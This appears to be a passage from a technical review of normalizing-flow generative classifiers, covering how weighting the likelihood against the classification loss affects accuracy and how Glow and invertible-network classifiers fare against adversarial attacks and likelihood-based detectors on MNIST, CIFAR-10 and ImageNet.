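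The likelihood term can improve accuracy when labels are scarce, because it can learn from images without labels. With 1,000 labelled digits, adding the remaining MNIST images unlabelled cut the error from 6.61% to 0.99%. On SVHN the error fell from 19.26% to 5.90%. Some of the improvement came from two other techniques applied to the unlabelled images. One rewards confident predictions, and the other, virtual adversarial training, penalizes changes in the prediction under small worst-case perturbations.

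None of the experiments attacks the classifier with adversarial examples, so the paper's claim that the model is more robust concerns out-of-distribution inputs and shifts in the data.

### Whether a small weight penalizes the Jacobian

Nalisnick and colleagues do give a theoretical reason to expect that a low weight makes the classifier less sensitive to changes in its input. With the density written out, training maximizes

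$$\log p(y\mid x)+\lambda\log p_z(z)+\lambda\log|\det J|$$

The last term rewards sensitivity to the input. Regularization methods that penalize sensitivity usually use the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Lowering $\lambda$ from 1 is equivalent to keeping the full reward and subtracting $(1-\lambda)\log|\det J|$, which the group interprets as a Jacobian penalty that encourages robustness to input variations.

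The conclusion about robustness doesn't follow. The net coefficient of $\log|\det J|$ is $\lambda$, which is never negative, so lowering the weight shrinks the reward for a large determinant but never turns it into a penalty. At $\lambda=0$ the model is an ordinary classifier trained only on labels. If the Jacobian term explained sensitivity, this should be the least sensitive model in the family, yet small perturbations easily fool ordinary classifiers.

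The determinant is also a poor measure of what an attacker can exploit. Its absolute value is the product of the factors by which $f$ stretches space in different directions, whereas the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares. In two dimensions, a map that stretches one direction by 100 and scales another by 0.01 has the same determinant as the identity map, 1, but its squared Frobenius norm is about 10,000, while the identity's is 2. An attacker needs only one direction that is stretched a lot and affects the class scores.

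Finally, the classification head can undo any change of scale. An attack depends on the gradient of the log-odds, $J^{\top}(w_a-w_b)$, where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the head's weights for two classes. In the one-dimensional example from earlier, $f(x)=2x$ and the class weights differ by 2, so the gradient is 4. Halving the stretch to $f(x)=x$ and doubling the difference in weights keeps the gradient at 4. This halves the determinant without changing the distance to the decision boundary.

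For a linear flow $z=Ax$ with a linear head $W$, the scores are $WAx$. Since $A$ is invertible, a suitable $W$ can produce any linear classifier. The likelihood term depends only on $A$ and the classification term only on the product $WA$, so training can optimize each without compromising the other. Every positive weight $\lambda$ therefore gives the same classifier, with the same resistance to attack.

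Nalisnick and colleagues also suggest rescaling the variance of the latent Gaussian so that only the Jacobian term is weighted less. In one dimension, for data with standard deviation $s$, this changes the best stretch from $1/s$ to $\sqrt\lambda/s$. The features shrink, but a head with unrestricted weights can compensate by making those weights larger.

So $\lambda$ can affect robustness only because a nonlinear network has limited capacity and must use the same features for both terms. The MNIST and SVHN tables provide little evidence on whether the features that suit the likelihood are harder or easier to attack. On MNIST, the model with $\lambda=0$ makes slightly fewer mistakes than the one with $0.01/D$ but has more than twice its log loss, which suggests that its mistakes are more confident. If a lower weight worked as extra regularization, one would expect the opposite. On SVHN, though,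 the model with $\lambda=0$ has the lowest log loss of all. Neither result measures how far an image must move before its predicted label changes, which requires attacking models that differ only in $\lambda$, as Mackowiak and colleagues later did on ImageNet.

### Reweighting Glow

The same correction works for a flow with one latent Gaussian per class. Fetaya and colleagues, who had shown how little plain likelihood training cares about the label, also tried to fix it. Their reweighted loss is

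$$-\frac{\log p(x\mid y)}{D}-\log p(y\mid x)$$

To find $\lambda$, split $\log p(x\mid y)$ into its likelihood and classification parts as before. The loss becomes

$$-\frac1D\log p(x)-\Bigl(1+\frac1D\Bigr)\log p(y\mid x)$$

plus a constant, and dividing by the second coefficient gives $\lambda=1/(D+1)$. On CIFAR-10 that is 1/3073, practically the same as the hybrid model's $1/D$.

Fetaya and colleagues' other model also changes the latent space, using what they call a split prior. Following Jacobsen and colleagues' idea of separating logits from nuisance variables, it splits $z$ into a small part $z_s$, with one entry per class, and a large remainder $z_n$. Given the class, $z_s$ follows a Gaussian centred on that class's one-hot vector, and $z_n$ follows a Gaussian whose mean and variance depend on the class and on $z_s$. The classification loss can then act on the ten entries of $z_s$,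 leaving $z_n$ free to describe the image.

| Model | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits/dim | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits/dim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 96.9% | 0.95 | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Reweighted | 99.0% | 1.10 | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Split latent space | 99.3% | 1.00 | 84.0% | 3.53 |

All three models also received extra channels of random noise, which give the coupling layers more dimensions to transform. Their bits per dimension can therefore be compared with one another, but only approximately with values in other papers.

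Reweighting the likelihood and classification terms removes about three fifths of the classification errors on CIFAR-10. It also worsens the likelihood by 0.07 bits per dimension, which adds up to roughly 215 bits per image over 3072 values. Perfect knowledge of the label provides only 3.3 bits of information. An ideal model would gain the extra accuracy without losing any likelihood, so the 215 bits measure how poorly this network's features for describing pixels suit classification.

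The split latent space has a clearer advantage on MNIST, where it loses about 50 bits per image instead of 150 and is slightly more accurate. On CIFAR-10, its lead of 0.8 percentage points is about one and a half standard errors for a test set of 10,000 images, and the group says the difference is not huge.

To check that the problem isn't specific to flows, Fetaya and colleagues also trained a class-conditional PixelCNN++, which generates images pixel by pixel. Trained with plain likelihood, it scored 3.05 bits per dimension, better than any of the Glow models, but labelled only 25.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Dividing the likelihood by $D$ and multiplying the classification term by 1,000 raised accuracy to 85.8% but worsened the score to 3.34, an increase of about 890 bits per image.

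The group was pessimistic about these results because raising accuracy had noticeably reduced likelihood, and accuracy was still far from the state of the art. They suggested that useful conditional generative models might need a fundamentally different approach to training. They tried one by adding a generative adversarial network, in which a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones, but it proved very hard to train.

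### A loss from the information bottleneck

A research group in Heidelberg looked at the same trade-off and was much more optimistic. Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, derive a weighted loss from an existing principle instead of adding the weight by hand. The information bottleneck says that a good representation $z$ keeps information about the label and discards other information about the input. Training should therefore minimize

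$$I(x;z)-\beta\,I(y;z)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the label counts.

A flow discards no information, so it seems poorly suited to an information bottleneck. If $z=f(x)$ and $f$ is invertible, $z$ determines $x$ exactly, and $I(x;z)$ is infinite. Ardizzone and colleagues make the mutual information finite by adding faint Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to the network's input. For a single Gaussian pixel with a standard deviation of 0.25 and $\sigma=0.001$, the noisy value carries about 8 bits of information about the clean one. Each tenfold reduction in $\sigma$ adds another 3.3 bits, so the mutual information diverges as $\sigma$ goes to zero.

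With the noise in place, one can calculate the first term. Mutual information is the entropy of $z$ minus the entropy that remains once $x$ is known:

1. The entropy of $z$ is the average of $-\log p(z)$. The true distribution of $z$ is unknown, so the model's own density, a mixture of the class Gaussians, takes its place. The group calls the resulting quantity mutual cross-information.
2. Once $x$ is known, the only randomness left in $z$ comes from the noise. For small $\sigma$ the network acts on it almost linearly, so $z$ is approximately Gaussian with covariance $\sigma^2JJ^{\top}$.
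3. The entropy of that Gaussian is $\log|\det J|+D\log\sigma$ plus a constant.

Subtracting gives

$$\mathbb E\bigl[-\log p(z)-\log|\det J|\bigr]-D\log\sigma+\text{constant}$$

By the change-of-variables formula, the expression in brackets is $-\log p(x+\varepsilon)$. The term with $\sigma$ is enormous, but it doesn't depend on the network, so training can ignore it. The term meant to make the network discard information about the input therefore reduces to the ordinary likelihood term.

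In practice the group set $\sigma=0.001$, about a quarter of one brightness level. In a test with 25 models, varying the noise below that value hardly changed the results.

The first term cannot literally be an incentive to amplify the noise until $x$ becomes harder to recover from $z$, although Ardizzone and colleagues explain it that way. As a step in their own proof shows, mutual information doesn't change under an invertible map, so $I(x;f(x+\varepsilon))$ equals $I(x;x+\varepsilon)$ for every flow $f$. The data and the noise fix this value before training starts. Training can reduce only the gap between the cross-information and the true information, which is the model's divergence from the noisy data.

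Ardizzone and colleagues recount that the variational information bottleneck made ordinary classifiers more resistant to overfitting and adversarial attacks. That method learns to ignore most of the input, which removes details an attacker could have used. The flow retains everything apart from the faint noise, so this argument for robustness doesn't apply to it.

### How the classification term separates the classes

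The second part of the loss, $-\beta\log p(y\mid x)$, is the classification term. To see what it does to the latent space, consider one training image with latent vector $z$ and label $y$, and write $p_k$ for the probability the model gives class $k$. The class centres $\mu_k$ are learned along with the network, and each gradient step moves them along the line through $z$. Differentiating the full loss, $-\log p(x)-\beta\log p(y\mid x)$, shows that centre $k$ moves in the direction

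$$\bigl[(1-\beta)\,p_k+\beta\,\mathbb 1(k=y)\bigr](z-\mu_k)$$

where $\mathbb 1(k=y)$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A positive bracket pulls the centre towards the image, and a negative one pushes it away.

The likelihood term doesn't use the label, so it attracts every centre in proportion to $p_k$. The classification term attracts the correct centre and repels the wrong ones. For a wrong class, the net attraction is $(1-\beta)p_k$, so wrong centres don't move when $\beta=1$, and the two terms together repel them when $\beta$ is above 1.

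Setting $\beta=1$ weights both terms equally, which makes the objective plain class-conditional likelihood. In the one-dimensional example, an image of class $+1$ lies at $z=0.6$ and the wrong class has a probability of 23%. At $\beta=1$, the loss pulls the correct centre with strength 1 and exerts no force on the wrong one. At $\beta=3072$, it pulls the correct centre with strength about 712 and pushes the wrong one away with strength about 711. Ardizzone and colleagues conclude that without repulsion the centres tend to collapse together, and the flow then models images without regard to their classes.

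With hard labels, repulsion never fully stops because $p_k$ never reaches zero, and the centres keep drifting apart until training becomes unstable. The group prevents this with label smoothing, which moves a small share (0.05) of each label's probability onto the other classes.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

In their experiments, Ardizzone and colleagues divide the likelihood term by the number of dimensions and call the new weight $\gamma=\beta/D$. They compare their flow with an ordinary ResNet, with the same invertible network trained as a softmax classifier, and with flows trained on plain likelihood. In one of these likelihood-trained flows, they fix the class centres on a sphere to keep them from collapsing.

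The calibration error in the table combines three measures of the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better. The last column gives the ROC-AUC of a two-sided likelihood test for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images with faint random noise from clean ones.

| Model | Error | Bits/dim | Calibration error | Noise detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, likelihood term only | – | 4.80 | – | 91.1% |
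| Flow, plain class-conditional likelihood | 61.75% | 4.81 | 12.61% | 91.0% |
| The same, with fixed class centres | 40.04% | 4.83 | 24.75% | 91.0% |
| Flow, $\gamma=1$ | 10.27% | 5.25 | 1.26% | 77.2% |
| Flow, classification term only | 8.72% | 17.27 | 3.98% | 50.2% |
| Invertible softmax classifier | 9.22% | – | 4.19% | – |
| ResNet | 6.51% | – | 6.23% | – |

Tuning the weight raises the flow's accuracy from below 50% to almost 90%. At $\gamma=1$, the flow is still 3.8 percentage points less accurate than the ResNet. A gap of 2.2 points remains when the flow trains on labels alone, so most of the difference isn't due to the likelihood, which suggests that the invertible architecture is responsible.

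The model with fixed centres tests the explanation about collapsing centres. Its centres can't collapse, and it classifies better than the plain flow, but it still gets 40% of the images wrong. Keeping the centres apart is therefore not enough. The network also has to map each image to the right centre, which the plain loss does little to encourage.

Ardizzone and colleagues describe $\gamma=1$ as the most favourable setting, with a penalty of only 10% in both likelihood and classification. That is about right for the density, since 5.25 bits per dimension is 9% more than 4.80. But the difference is almost 1,400 bits per image, more than three times the gap between Glow and RealNVP. The error rate is 18% higher than with the classification term alone, and 11% higher than that of the invertible softmax classifier.

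The flow at $\gamma=1$ has by far the best-calibrated confidence of all the models, including the ResNet, which is an advantage of choosing a weight between the two extremes. But good calibration is little evidence of robustness to attack, because calibration is averaged over ordinary inputs, while attacks search near an image for the rare inputs on which the model is confidently wrong.

The noise column is more relevant to detecting attacks, and its scores fall as the classification term gets more weight. A flow trained mainly on likelihood detects faint noise with a ROC-AUC of 91%, but this drops to 77% at $\gamma=1$, and with the classification term alone the test is no better than guessing. Random noise isn't an attack, but if perturbations are detectable because the likelihood is sensitive to small irregularities, then the weight that improves the classifier also makes attacks harder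 to detect.

CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, shows the same pattern with larger gaps. The plain flow misclassifies 97.92% of the images, little better than the 99% expected from guessing. At $\gamma=0.1$ the error is 42.57%, against 33.78% with the classification term alone and 29.27% for the ResNet. The best value of $\gamma$ also shifts. Models with $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=10$ behave almost as if they had no likelihood term. Ardizzone and colleagues explain that the harder task leaves a larger classification loss, which dominates at the same $\gamma$. A weight tuned on one dataset therefore can't simply be reused on another.

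The group also sampled images from each class to see what the flow had learned. For frogs it generated only textures, which they take to mean that the model recognizes frogs by texture alone. The flow still seems to rely on a single cue even though it models the whole image, contrary to the early hopes for generative classifiers.

The paper names resistance to adversarial attacks as one of the main advantages of the variational information bottleneck but says that it does not examine it. Of the three groups, only Fetaya and colleagues tested their reweighted flows against such attacks.

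### The weights on one scale

The papers define their weights differently, and the same symbol can mean different things. In the theoretical part of Ardizzone and colleagues' paper, $\beta$ multiplies the classification term while the likelihood term has weight 1, so $\lambda=1/\beta$. In their experiments, $\lambda=1/(\gamma D)$.

In their later ImageNet study, Mackowiak and colleagues again call the weight $\beta$ and say only that it differs from the original bottleneck weight by a constant factor. Their published losses show that this factor is the number of input dimensions, $D$. Between the model without a classification term and the one with $\beta=1$, the likelihood loss rises by 1.21 nats and the density score by 1.75 bits per dimension. Since 1.21 nats equal 1.75 bits, the loss must be an average per dimension. If it were a total, 1.21 nats spread over 150,528 input values would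 change the score by only about 0.00001. Ardizzone's doctoral thesis, *Conditional Invertible Generative Models for Supervised Problems*, confirms this by reporting the same ImageNet models with the weight named $\gamma$ and defined as $\beta/D$, where $\beta$ is the original weight.

The table converts all the weights. The column $\lambda D$ shows the weight on the likelihood after averaging over dimensions.

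| Model and data | Weight in the paper | $\lambda D$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain class-conditional flow, CIFAR-10 | $\beta=1$ | 3072 | 1 |
| Nalisnick and colleagues, SVHN | $\lambda=10/D$ to $0.1/D$ | 10 to 0.1 | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ to $3.3\times10^{-5}$ |
| Fetaya and colleagues, reweighted Glow, CIFAR-10 | likelihood divided by $D$ | 1 | $3.3\times10^{-4}$ |
| Fetaya and colleagues, PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | classification term times 1,000 | 0.001 | $3.3\times10^{-7}$ |
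| Ardizzone and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | $\gamma=1$ | 1 | $3.3\times10^{-4}$ |
| Ardizzone and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | $\gamma=0.1$ | 10 | $3.3\times10^{-3}$ |
| Mackowiak and colleagues, ImageNet | $\beta=1$ to $32$ | 1 to 0.03 | $6.6\times10^{-6}$ to $2.1\times10^{-7}$ |

Almost all the flows that classify well have a $\lambda D$ of 10 or less, hundreds of times below plain likelihood. But models with the same weight can perform very differently. The reweighted Glow and the information-bottleneck flow have practically the same $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10, yet the first has an error of 16.8% at 3.54 bits per dimension and the second 10.27% at 5.25. The density scores aren't strictly comparable, because one group padded its images with noise channels and the other used much fainter noise. The architectures and training schedules also differ, so $\lambda$ can rank models only within one of these experiments.

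The conversion also shows that $\beta=1$ gives the label 150,528 times as much weight in the ImageNet study as in the 2020 derivation, where it means plain likelihood, the setting that fails. Even the most generative classifier in the ImageNet study is therefore very far from plain likelihood training.

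## Whether Glow classifiers withstand attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Fetaya and colleagues summed up their attack results in the title of an early version of their paper, *Conditional Generative Models are not Robust* (2019).

The attacks targeted two Glow classifiers on each dataset, one trained with the reweighted loss and one that also splits the latent space. They were not run on the flow trained on plain likelihood, or on an ordinary network for comparison. The results therefore show how well these models withstand the attacks, but not whether the likelihood term helped.

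### Budgets and thresholds

An attack counts as successful only if it stays within an $L_2$ distance of 1.5 on MNIST or 33/255 on CIFAR-10, where the pixel range has length 1. The MNIST limit allows an attack to turn two pixels from black to white. The CIFAR-10 limit is far tighter. A change of that size spread evenly over all 3072 values in an image alters each one by 0.6 of a brightness level, which is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

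Even before any attack, the MNIST detector is both more sensitive and less prone to false alarms than the CIFAR-10 detector. With thresholds of 1.4 bits per dimension on MNIST and 4 on CIFAR-10, the detector rejects an average digit once it becomes about 300 bits less likely, and an average photograph once it becomes about 1,400 bits less likely. It accepts every clean test digit but rejects 21.4% of clean test photographs.

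The group ran the Carlini-Wagner attack and the gradient-free boundary attack, each in a plain and a detection-aware version.

### What the attacks achieved

In the table, "fooled" is the share of attacks that produced a wrong label within the budget. "Undetected" is the share that did so and also passed the likelihood threshold.

| Data and attack | Detection-aware | Reweighted: fooled | Reweighted: undetected | Split: fooled | Split: undetected |
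|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | no | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | yes | 100% | 17% | 100% | 14% |
| MNIST, boundary | no | 82% | 43% | 80% | 36% |
| MNIST, boundary | yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | no | 97% | 0% | 0% (see below) | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | yes | 99% | 6% | 100% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, boundary | no | 100% | 67% | 100% | 72% |
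| CIFAR-10, boundary | yes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For both models on both datasets, at least one attack causes a misclassification within the budget every time, so any protection must come from the detector.

On the reweighted CIFAR-10 model, the plain Carlini-Wagner attack produced a wrong label 97% of the time, but the detector caught nearly all of these images. The detector caught only 33% of the plain boundary attack's images on that model and 28% on the split one, even though this attack does not account for the detector. The detection-aware boundary attack evaded it every time. The detector also rejects 21.4% of clean photographs, so an alarm is weak evidence of tampering.

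A rough calculation shows how a likelihood test can detect a perturbation smaller than one brightness level, as it did with the Carlini-Wagner images. With the pixel range set to 1, the reweighted model's average score of 3.54 bits per dimension means an average log-density of $8-3.54=4.46$ bits per dimension. A standard Gaussian contributes about −2.05 bits, so the log-determinant must contribute about 6.5. The flow therefore stretches its input by a factor of about $2^{6.5}\approx90$ in a typical direction.

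For a change of length 0.13 to make an average image 1,400 bits less likely through the Gaussian term alone, the flow must stretch it by a factor of about 120 if it pushes the latent vector straight away from the origin, or about 340 if it pushes the vector sideways. The flow probably stretches some directions that much. A gradient attack follows the directions in which the class scores change fastest, and these are likely to be among the most stretched. An attack that takes the shortest route to a new class may therefore be detectable from the drop in likelihood.

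### An entry that does not fit

According to the table, the plain Carlini-Wagner attack never fooled the split model on CIFAR-10. The ICLR 2020 conference version also lists "0% (0%)" for this case, so the entry is not a copying error in just one version.

The plain attack's result probably doesn't reflect the model's actual robustness. The detection-aware version fooled this model 100% of the time within the same budget, even though it solves a harder problem, minimizing the same loss with an extra term. Every misclassified input it found would also have counted as a success for the plain attack. The boundary attack also fooled the model every time.

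Either the entry is a misprint, perhaps for "0% (100%)", or the plain attack failed to run properly on this model. The published results aren't enough to tell which. In both cases, the entry isn't evidence that the split latent space resists gradient attacks. If the attack never produced a wrong label, the 0% in the "undetected" column isn't evidence about the detector either, because there was nothing to detect.

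### Why the gradient attack did worse

In every CIFAR-10 case, the detection-aware boundary attack found an image within the budget that was misclassified and undetected. The detection-aware Carlini-Wagner attack had the same goal and budget, plus full access to the model's gradients, but it succeeded in 3% to 6% of cases. The boundary attack's results show that it missed images that existed in the remaining cases.

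*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, says that gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse than gradient-based ones, both on average and on individual images. It treats the reverse result, which occurred here, as strong evidence of gradient masking. Had Fetaya and colleagues run only the gradient attack, they would have reported a detector that stops at least 94% of adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, when the true figure at this budget is 0%.

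The detection-aware Carlini-Wagner attack failed to change the label and control the likelihood at the same time. Gradient masking in the narrow sense, where gradients vanish or point in useless directions, doesn't seem to fully explain this failure. The attack still changed the label 99% to 100% of the time, so the gradient of the class scores was usable. The gradient of the likelihood is usable too, since Pope and Balaji (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, found Glow and RealNVP extremely sensitive to attacks that raise or lower their likelihood scores.

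The form of the loss may be the cause. An image that misses the CIFAR-10 threshold by only 0.1 bits per dimension incurs a penalty of about 210 nats from the added likelihood term, whereas changing a confident label takes a shift of a few tens of nats. Without carefully tuned loss weights, the search may alternate between restoring the likelihood and changing the label without ever satisfying both conditions.

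Tramèr and colleagues met similar problems in the thirteen defences they circumvented. They advise attackers to avoid additional loss terms unless necessary and to try different optimizers on the remaining loss. Five of their thirteen attacks involved changing the optimizer or its settings. They also list decision-based attacks, such as the boundary attack, as an option when a loss is hard to differentiate.

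Randomness is another possible cause. The Glow models receive extra channels of uniform noise, and on CIFAR-10 this noise typically lies about 0.125 from its mean, a distance nearly equal to the attack budget. If the model draws fresh noise at every step, each gradient is partly random, and the standard remedy is to average it over many draws. Fetaya and colleagues do not say whether they did this or held the noise fixed. Fresh noise would also make the boundary attack look more successful than it is, because the attack could accept an image that fooled the model on only a single draw. The exact 100% therefore warrants some caution, though this effect could hardly explain a gap as wide as 6% to 100%.

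A cleaner experiment would start the gradient attack from the images that the boundary attack found and try to shrink the perturbation. This would show whether the gradient attack fails only because of where it starts or fails from any starting point.

### The zero on MNIST

In Fetaya and colleagues' table, the plain boundary attack produced undetected wrong labels for 43% of digits on the reweighted MNIST model and 36% on the split one, which conflicts with their description of these models as robust. The detection-aware boundary attack scored 0%, but only because its search failed: the images found by the plain attack lie within the budget and pass the threshold, so they meet all of its requirements.

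An attacker with a copy of the model can exploit this by running the plain attack, checking each result against the threshold, and submitting the ones that pass.

Together, the attacks cause undetected misclassifications on at least 43% of digits for the reweighted model, and on up to 60% if the Carlini-Wagner and boundary attacks succeeded on entirely different digits. For the split model, the range is 36% to 51%. A stronger attack could only raise these numbers. Fetaya and colleagues point out that Li and colleagues tested the deep Bayes classifiers without a boundary attack, so the failure rates measured for those classifiers could also rise under stronger attacks.

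The MNIST detector worked far better than anything tried on CIFAR-10. It caught about half of the misclassifications caused by the plain boundary attack (48% on the reweighted model and 55% on the split one) without rejecting any clean test digits.

Surprisingly, the detection-aware boundary attack does worse than the plain version because it can keep only images that pass the detection threshold as it moves from the target class toward the original image. The plain version can cross a region of unlikely images. Fetaya and colleagues suspected that such a region separates the classes on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, and they tested this by blending images.

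### Blending two images

The test takes two real images from different classes, $x_0$ and $x_1$, both correctly labelled and both accepted by the detector. It then scores the blends

$$x_\alpha=\alpha x_1+(1-\alpha)x_0$$

as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Fetaya and colleagues used 1,487 pairs from MNIST and 1,179 from CIFAR-10, and sampled 100 values of $\alpha$ to check whether an entire path stays acceptable to the detector.

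On MNIST, the likelihood falls as the blend moves away from either real digit, and the probabilities of both original classes drop quickly. Only 0.5% of the paths, about seven pairs, stay above the likelihood threshold throughout. On CIFAR-10, the detector accepts 100% of the blends. Their average likelihood is slightly higher than that of the real photographs at the two ends, and the predicted class changes smoothly from one photograph's class to the other's.

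No CIFAR-10 blend fell below the threshold, whereas nearly every MNIST path did so at some point. This contrast matters more than the group's comparison of the 100% pass rate for CIFAR-10 blends with the 78.6% rate for clean CIFAR-10 images. That comparison overstates the effect because the test used only end images that had already passed.

Contrast probably explains part of this. An equal blend of two unrelated photographs has about half the pixel variance of either, and flows assign higher likelihood to images with lower contrast. If the flow's prediction errors on the two photographs were independent and Gaussian, blending would shrink the typical error by a factor of $\sqrt2$, raising the log-likelihood by half a bit per value, or about 1,500 bits per image. Fetaya and colleagues observed only a slight rise, presumably because the blend also lays the edges of one photograph over the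 smooth areas of the other, where the flow had been predicting well. Blended digits don't benefit in the same way, because their background was already black and they contain two overlapping grey strokes, which few real digits have.

The test explains the first stage of the boundary attack's search. On CIFAR-10, the attack can move in a straight line from an image of a truck towards one of a frog without triggering the detector. On MNIST, it gets stuck near its starting image, far outside the budget. The test doesn't cover the second stage, in which the attack follows the decision boundary to a point very close to the original image. The blended images are also not adversarial examples, because most lie far beyond the budget and a person might struggle to say what an even mixture of a frog and a truck shows.

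A valley of low likelihood between two classes blocks one kind of search but does not make the area around each image safe. The MNIST models have this valley, yet an attack that may cross it succeeds on 36% to 43% of digits.

### Digits on photographic backgrounds

CIFAR-10 differs from MNIST in many ways, including colour, the number of input values and how hard the classes are to tell apart. To isolate the effect of how hard the images are to model, Fetaya and colleagues built background-MNIST. They replaced the black background of each digit with a random CIFAR-10 photograph converted to greyscale. The pixels that identify the digit stay the same, but the whole image becomes much harder to model. Blurring the photographs first makes the images easier to model.

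All of the background-MNIST models use the reweighted loss:

| Data | Accuracy | Bits/dim |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Background-MNIST, strong blur | 99% | 1.67 |
| Background-MNIST, light blur | 99% | 3.30 |
| Background-MNIST, no blur | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With unblurred backgrounds, the flow still labels 98% of digits correctly, but its density score is worse than on CIFAR-10. As on CIFAR-10, the likelihood does not dip between the classes when pairs of these images are blended.

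Making the images harder to model is enough to remove the valley. Colour and input size can't explain its absence, because the images are greyscale and have the same number of pixels as the padded MNIST images. Poor classification can't explain it either, because the classifier is nearly as accurate on these images as on plain MNIST.

The group attributes the effect to "class-unrelated entropy", the variation that remains once the class is known. They argue that on MNIST, much of the uncertainty about a pixel comes from not knowing which digit it belongs to. On CIFAR-10, knowing that an image shows a cat still leaves the cat's position and pose unknown.

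This is reasonable for single pixels but misleading for whole images. Nearly all the variation in all three datasets is unrelated to the class. The label accounts for only about 0.3% of the loss even on MNIST, 0.07% on the unblurred background-MNIST images and 0.03% on CIFAR-10.

A more likely explanation is that the backgrounds affect the likelihood more than the digits do. Two overlapping half-strength strokes may lower a flow's log-likelihood by a few hundred bits. On plain MNIST, clean images all score within a narrow range, so that drop is enough to trigger the detector. On a photographic background, blending two photographs can raise the likelihood enough to cancel the drop, and the ordinary variation between photographs can hide it.

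The blends mix digits and backgrounds at the same time, so the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the group's own, that the model "mashes" the classes together. Blending only the digits over a fixed background would separate the two. A dip in likelihood midway through those blends would mean that the flow still models half-digits as unusual, even though the detector could not use that information.

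Fetaya and colleagues also report no adversarial examples for Background-MNIST, only accuracy, density scores and blends. The detection-aware boundary attack would probably succeed there as it does on CIFAR-10, since the detector is no more of an obstacle. But the digits remain easy to classify, so an attack may need a larger perturbation to change the label. Running the attacks at each level of blur would show directly how the detector's protection weakens as the images get harder to model.

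### Later attacks on small images

Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2020) ran the closest later experiment in *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks*. They used projected gradient descent to attack a different kind of invertible network, an i-ResNet, which is built from the same kind of blocks as a residual flow. They modified its last layers to make the entire network invertible, and it classified 90.00% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Because they trained it as a classifier, without a likelihood term, and gave it no rejection threshold, the experiment tests an architecture that flows use, not a generative classifier.

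Three of the five attacks are standard. They include projected gradient descent and its single-step version, FGSM, both with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The group designed the other two, which use the flow's inverse.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Average $L_2$ change | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.98% | 1.73 | 0.008 |
| Projected gradient descent | 7.71% | 1.52 | 0.32 |
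| Carlini-Wagner | 7.81% | 0.085 | 44.7 |
| Inverse, with fixed wrong logits | 0.00% | 9.57 | 0.078 |
| Inverse, with optimized logits | 18.66% | 3.23 | 0.049 |

The Carlini-Wagner row is the most useful one to compare with the Glow results. The attack's average change of 0.085 is about two thirds of the maximum that Fetaya and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10, and it leaves under 8% of labels correct. Invertible networks of two quite different designs, one trained partly on likelihood and the other on labels alone, lose almost all their accuracy to changes of about the same size, so invertibility by itself evidently doesn't stabilize the label.

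The first of the group's own attacks picks logits that give a wrong label, adjusts the remaining outputs to keep the features before the last layer close to the original, and runs the network backwards to get an image. This is about four times faster than projected gradient descent because the optimization involves only the last layer. But a small change in the features often becomes a large change in the image. On average, the features moved by 0.06 and the pixels by 9.57. Many of the results are therefore not small perturbations, and the attack does not yet have a good way to keep the changes invisible.

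Bai and colleagues also examined how the standard attacks change the outputs that don't affect the label. They combined the logits from an attacked image with the remaining outputs from the clean one, and vice versa, then inverted each combination. Neither kind of combination gave a valid adversarial example, and many of the resulting images were unrecognizable. So the attacks change both parts of the output together. The group suggests that a detector could look for patterns in the non-logit outputs, but they did not build one, and an attacker who knew about such a detector could include those outputs in the loss.

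No one appears to have published an AutoAttack result for a flow classifier on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Other kinds of generative classifiers have had more attention. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) used AutoAttack to test a classifier built from a diffusion model, but on only 512 CIFAR-10 test images because the attack required so much computation.

Timing may partly explain the gap. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, dates the decline of interest in flows to around 2021 and 2022, when diffusion models and transformers overtook them. The decline came soon after the first attacks on flow classifiers, as AutoAttack was becoming the standard test. Interest revived in 2025 with TarFlow, a flow that a team at Apple built from transformer blocks.

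Recent work on robustness also tends to use flows for purposes other than classification. In *FlowPure* (2025), a continuous flow is meant to remove the adversarial perturbation from an image before a separate, ordinary classifier labels it. The evaluation includes projected gradient descent, Carlini-Wagner attacks and the individual attacks from AutoAttack. The AutoAttack tests assume that the attacker doesn't know about the cleaning step. The results measure how well the flow cleans images, not how well it would classify them.

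Running AutoAttack against only the Glow models' labels would add little, since existing attacks already change nearly every label. A strong gradient attack on the MNIST models that also tries to avoid detection would be more informative. The best published attack leaves 57% to 64% of digits either correctly labelled or flagged, and nobody has shown how many would remain so under this stronger test.

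## Whether more weight on the likelihood buys robustness on ImageNet

Fetaya and colleagues attacked only models with nearly the same generative weight, so their results can't show whether the likelihood term improves robustness. Mackowiak and colleagues trained one flow architecture on ImageNet at eight different weights and attacked every version in the same way, along with an ordinary ResNet-50 for reference. They wanted to know whether generative classifiers are naturally harder to fool on full-size photographs, as earlier work had reported for digits, and were not proposing a defence.

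### A flow built like a ResNet-50

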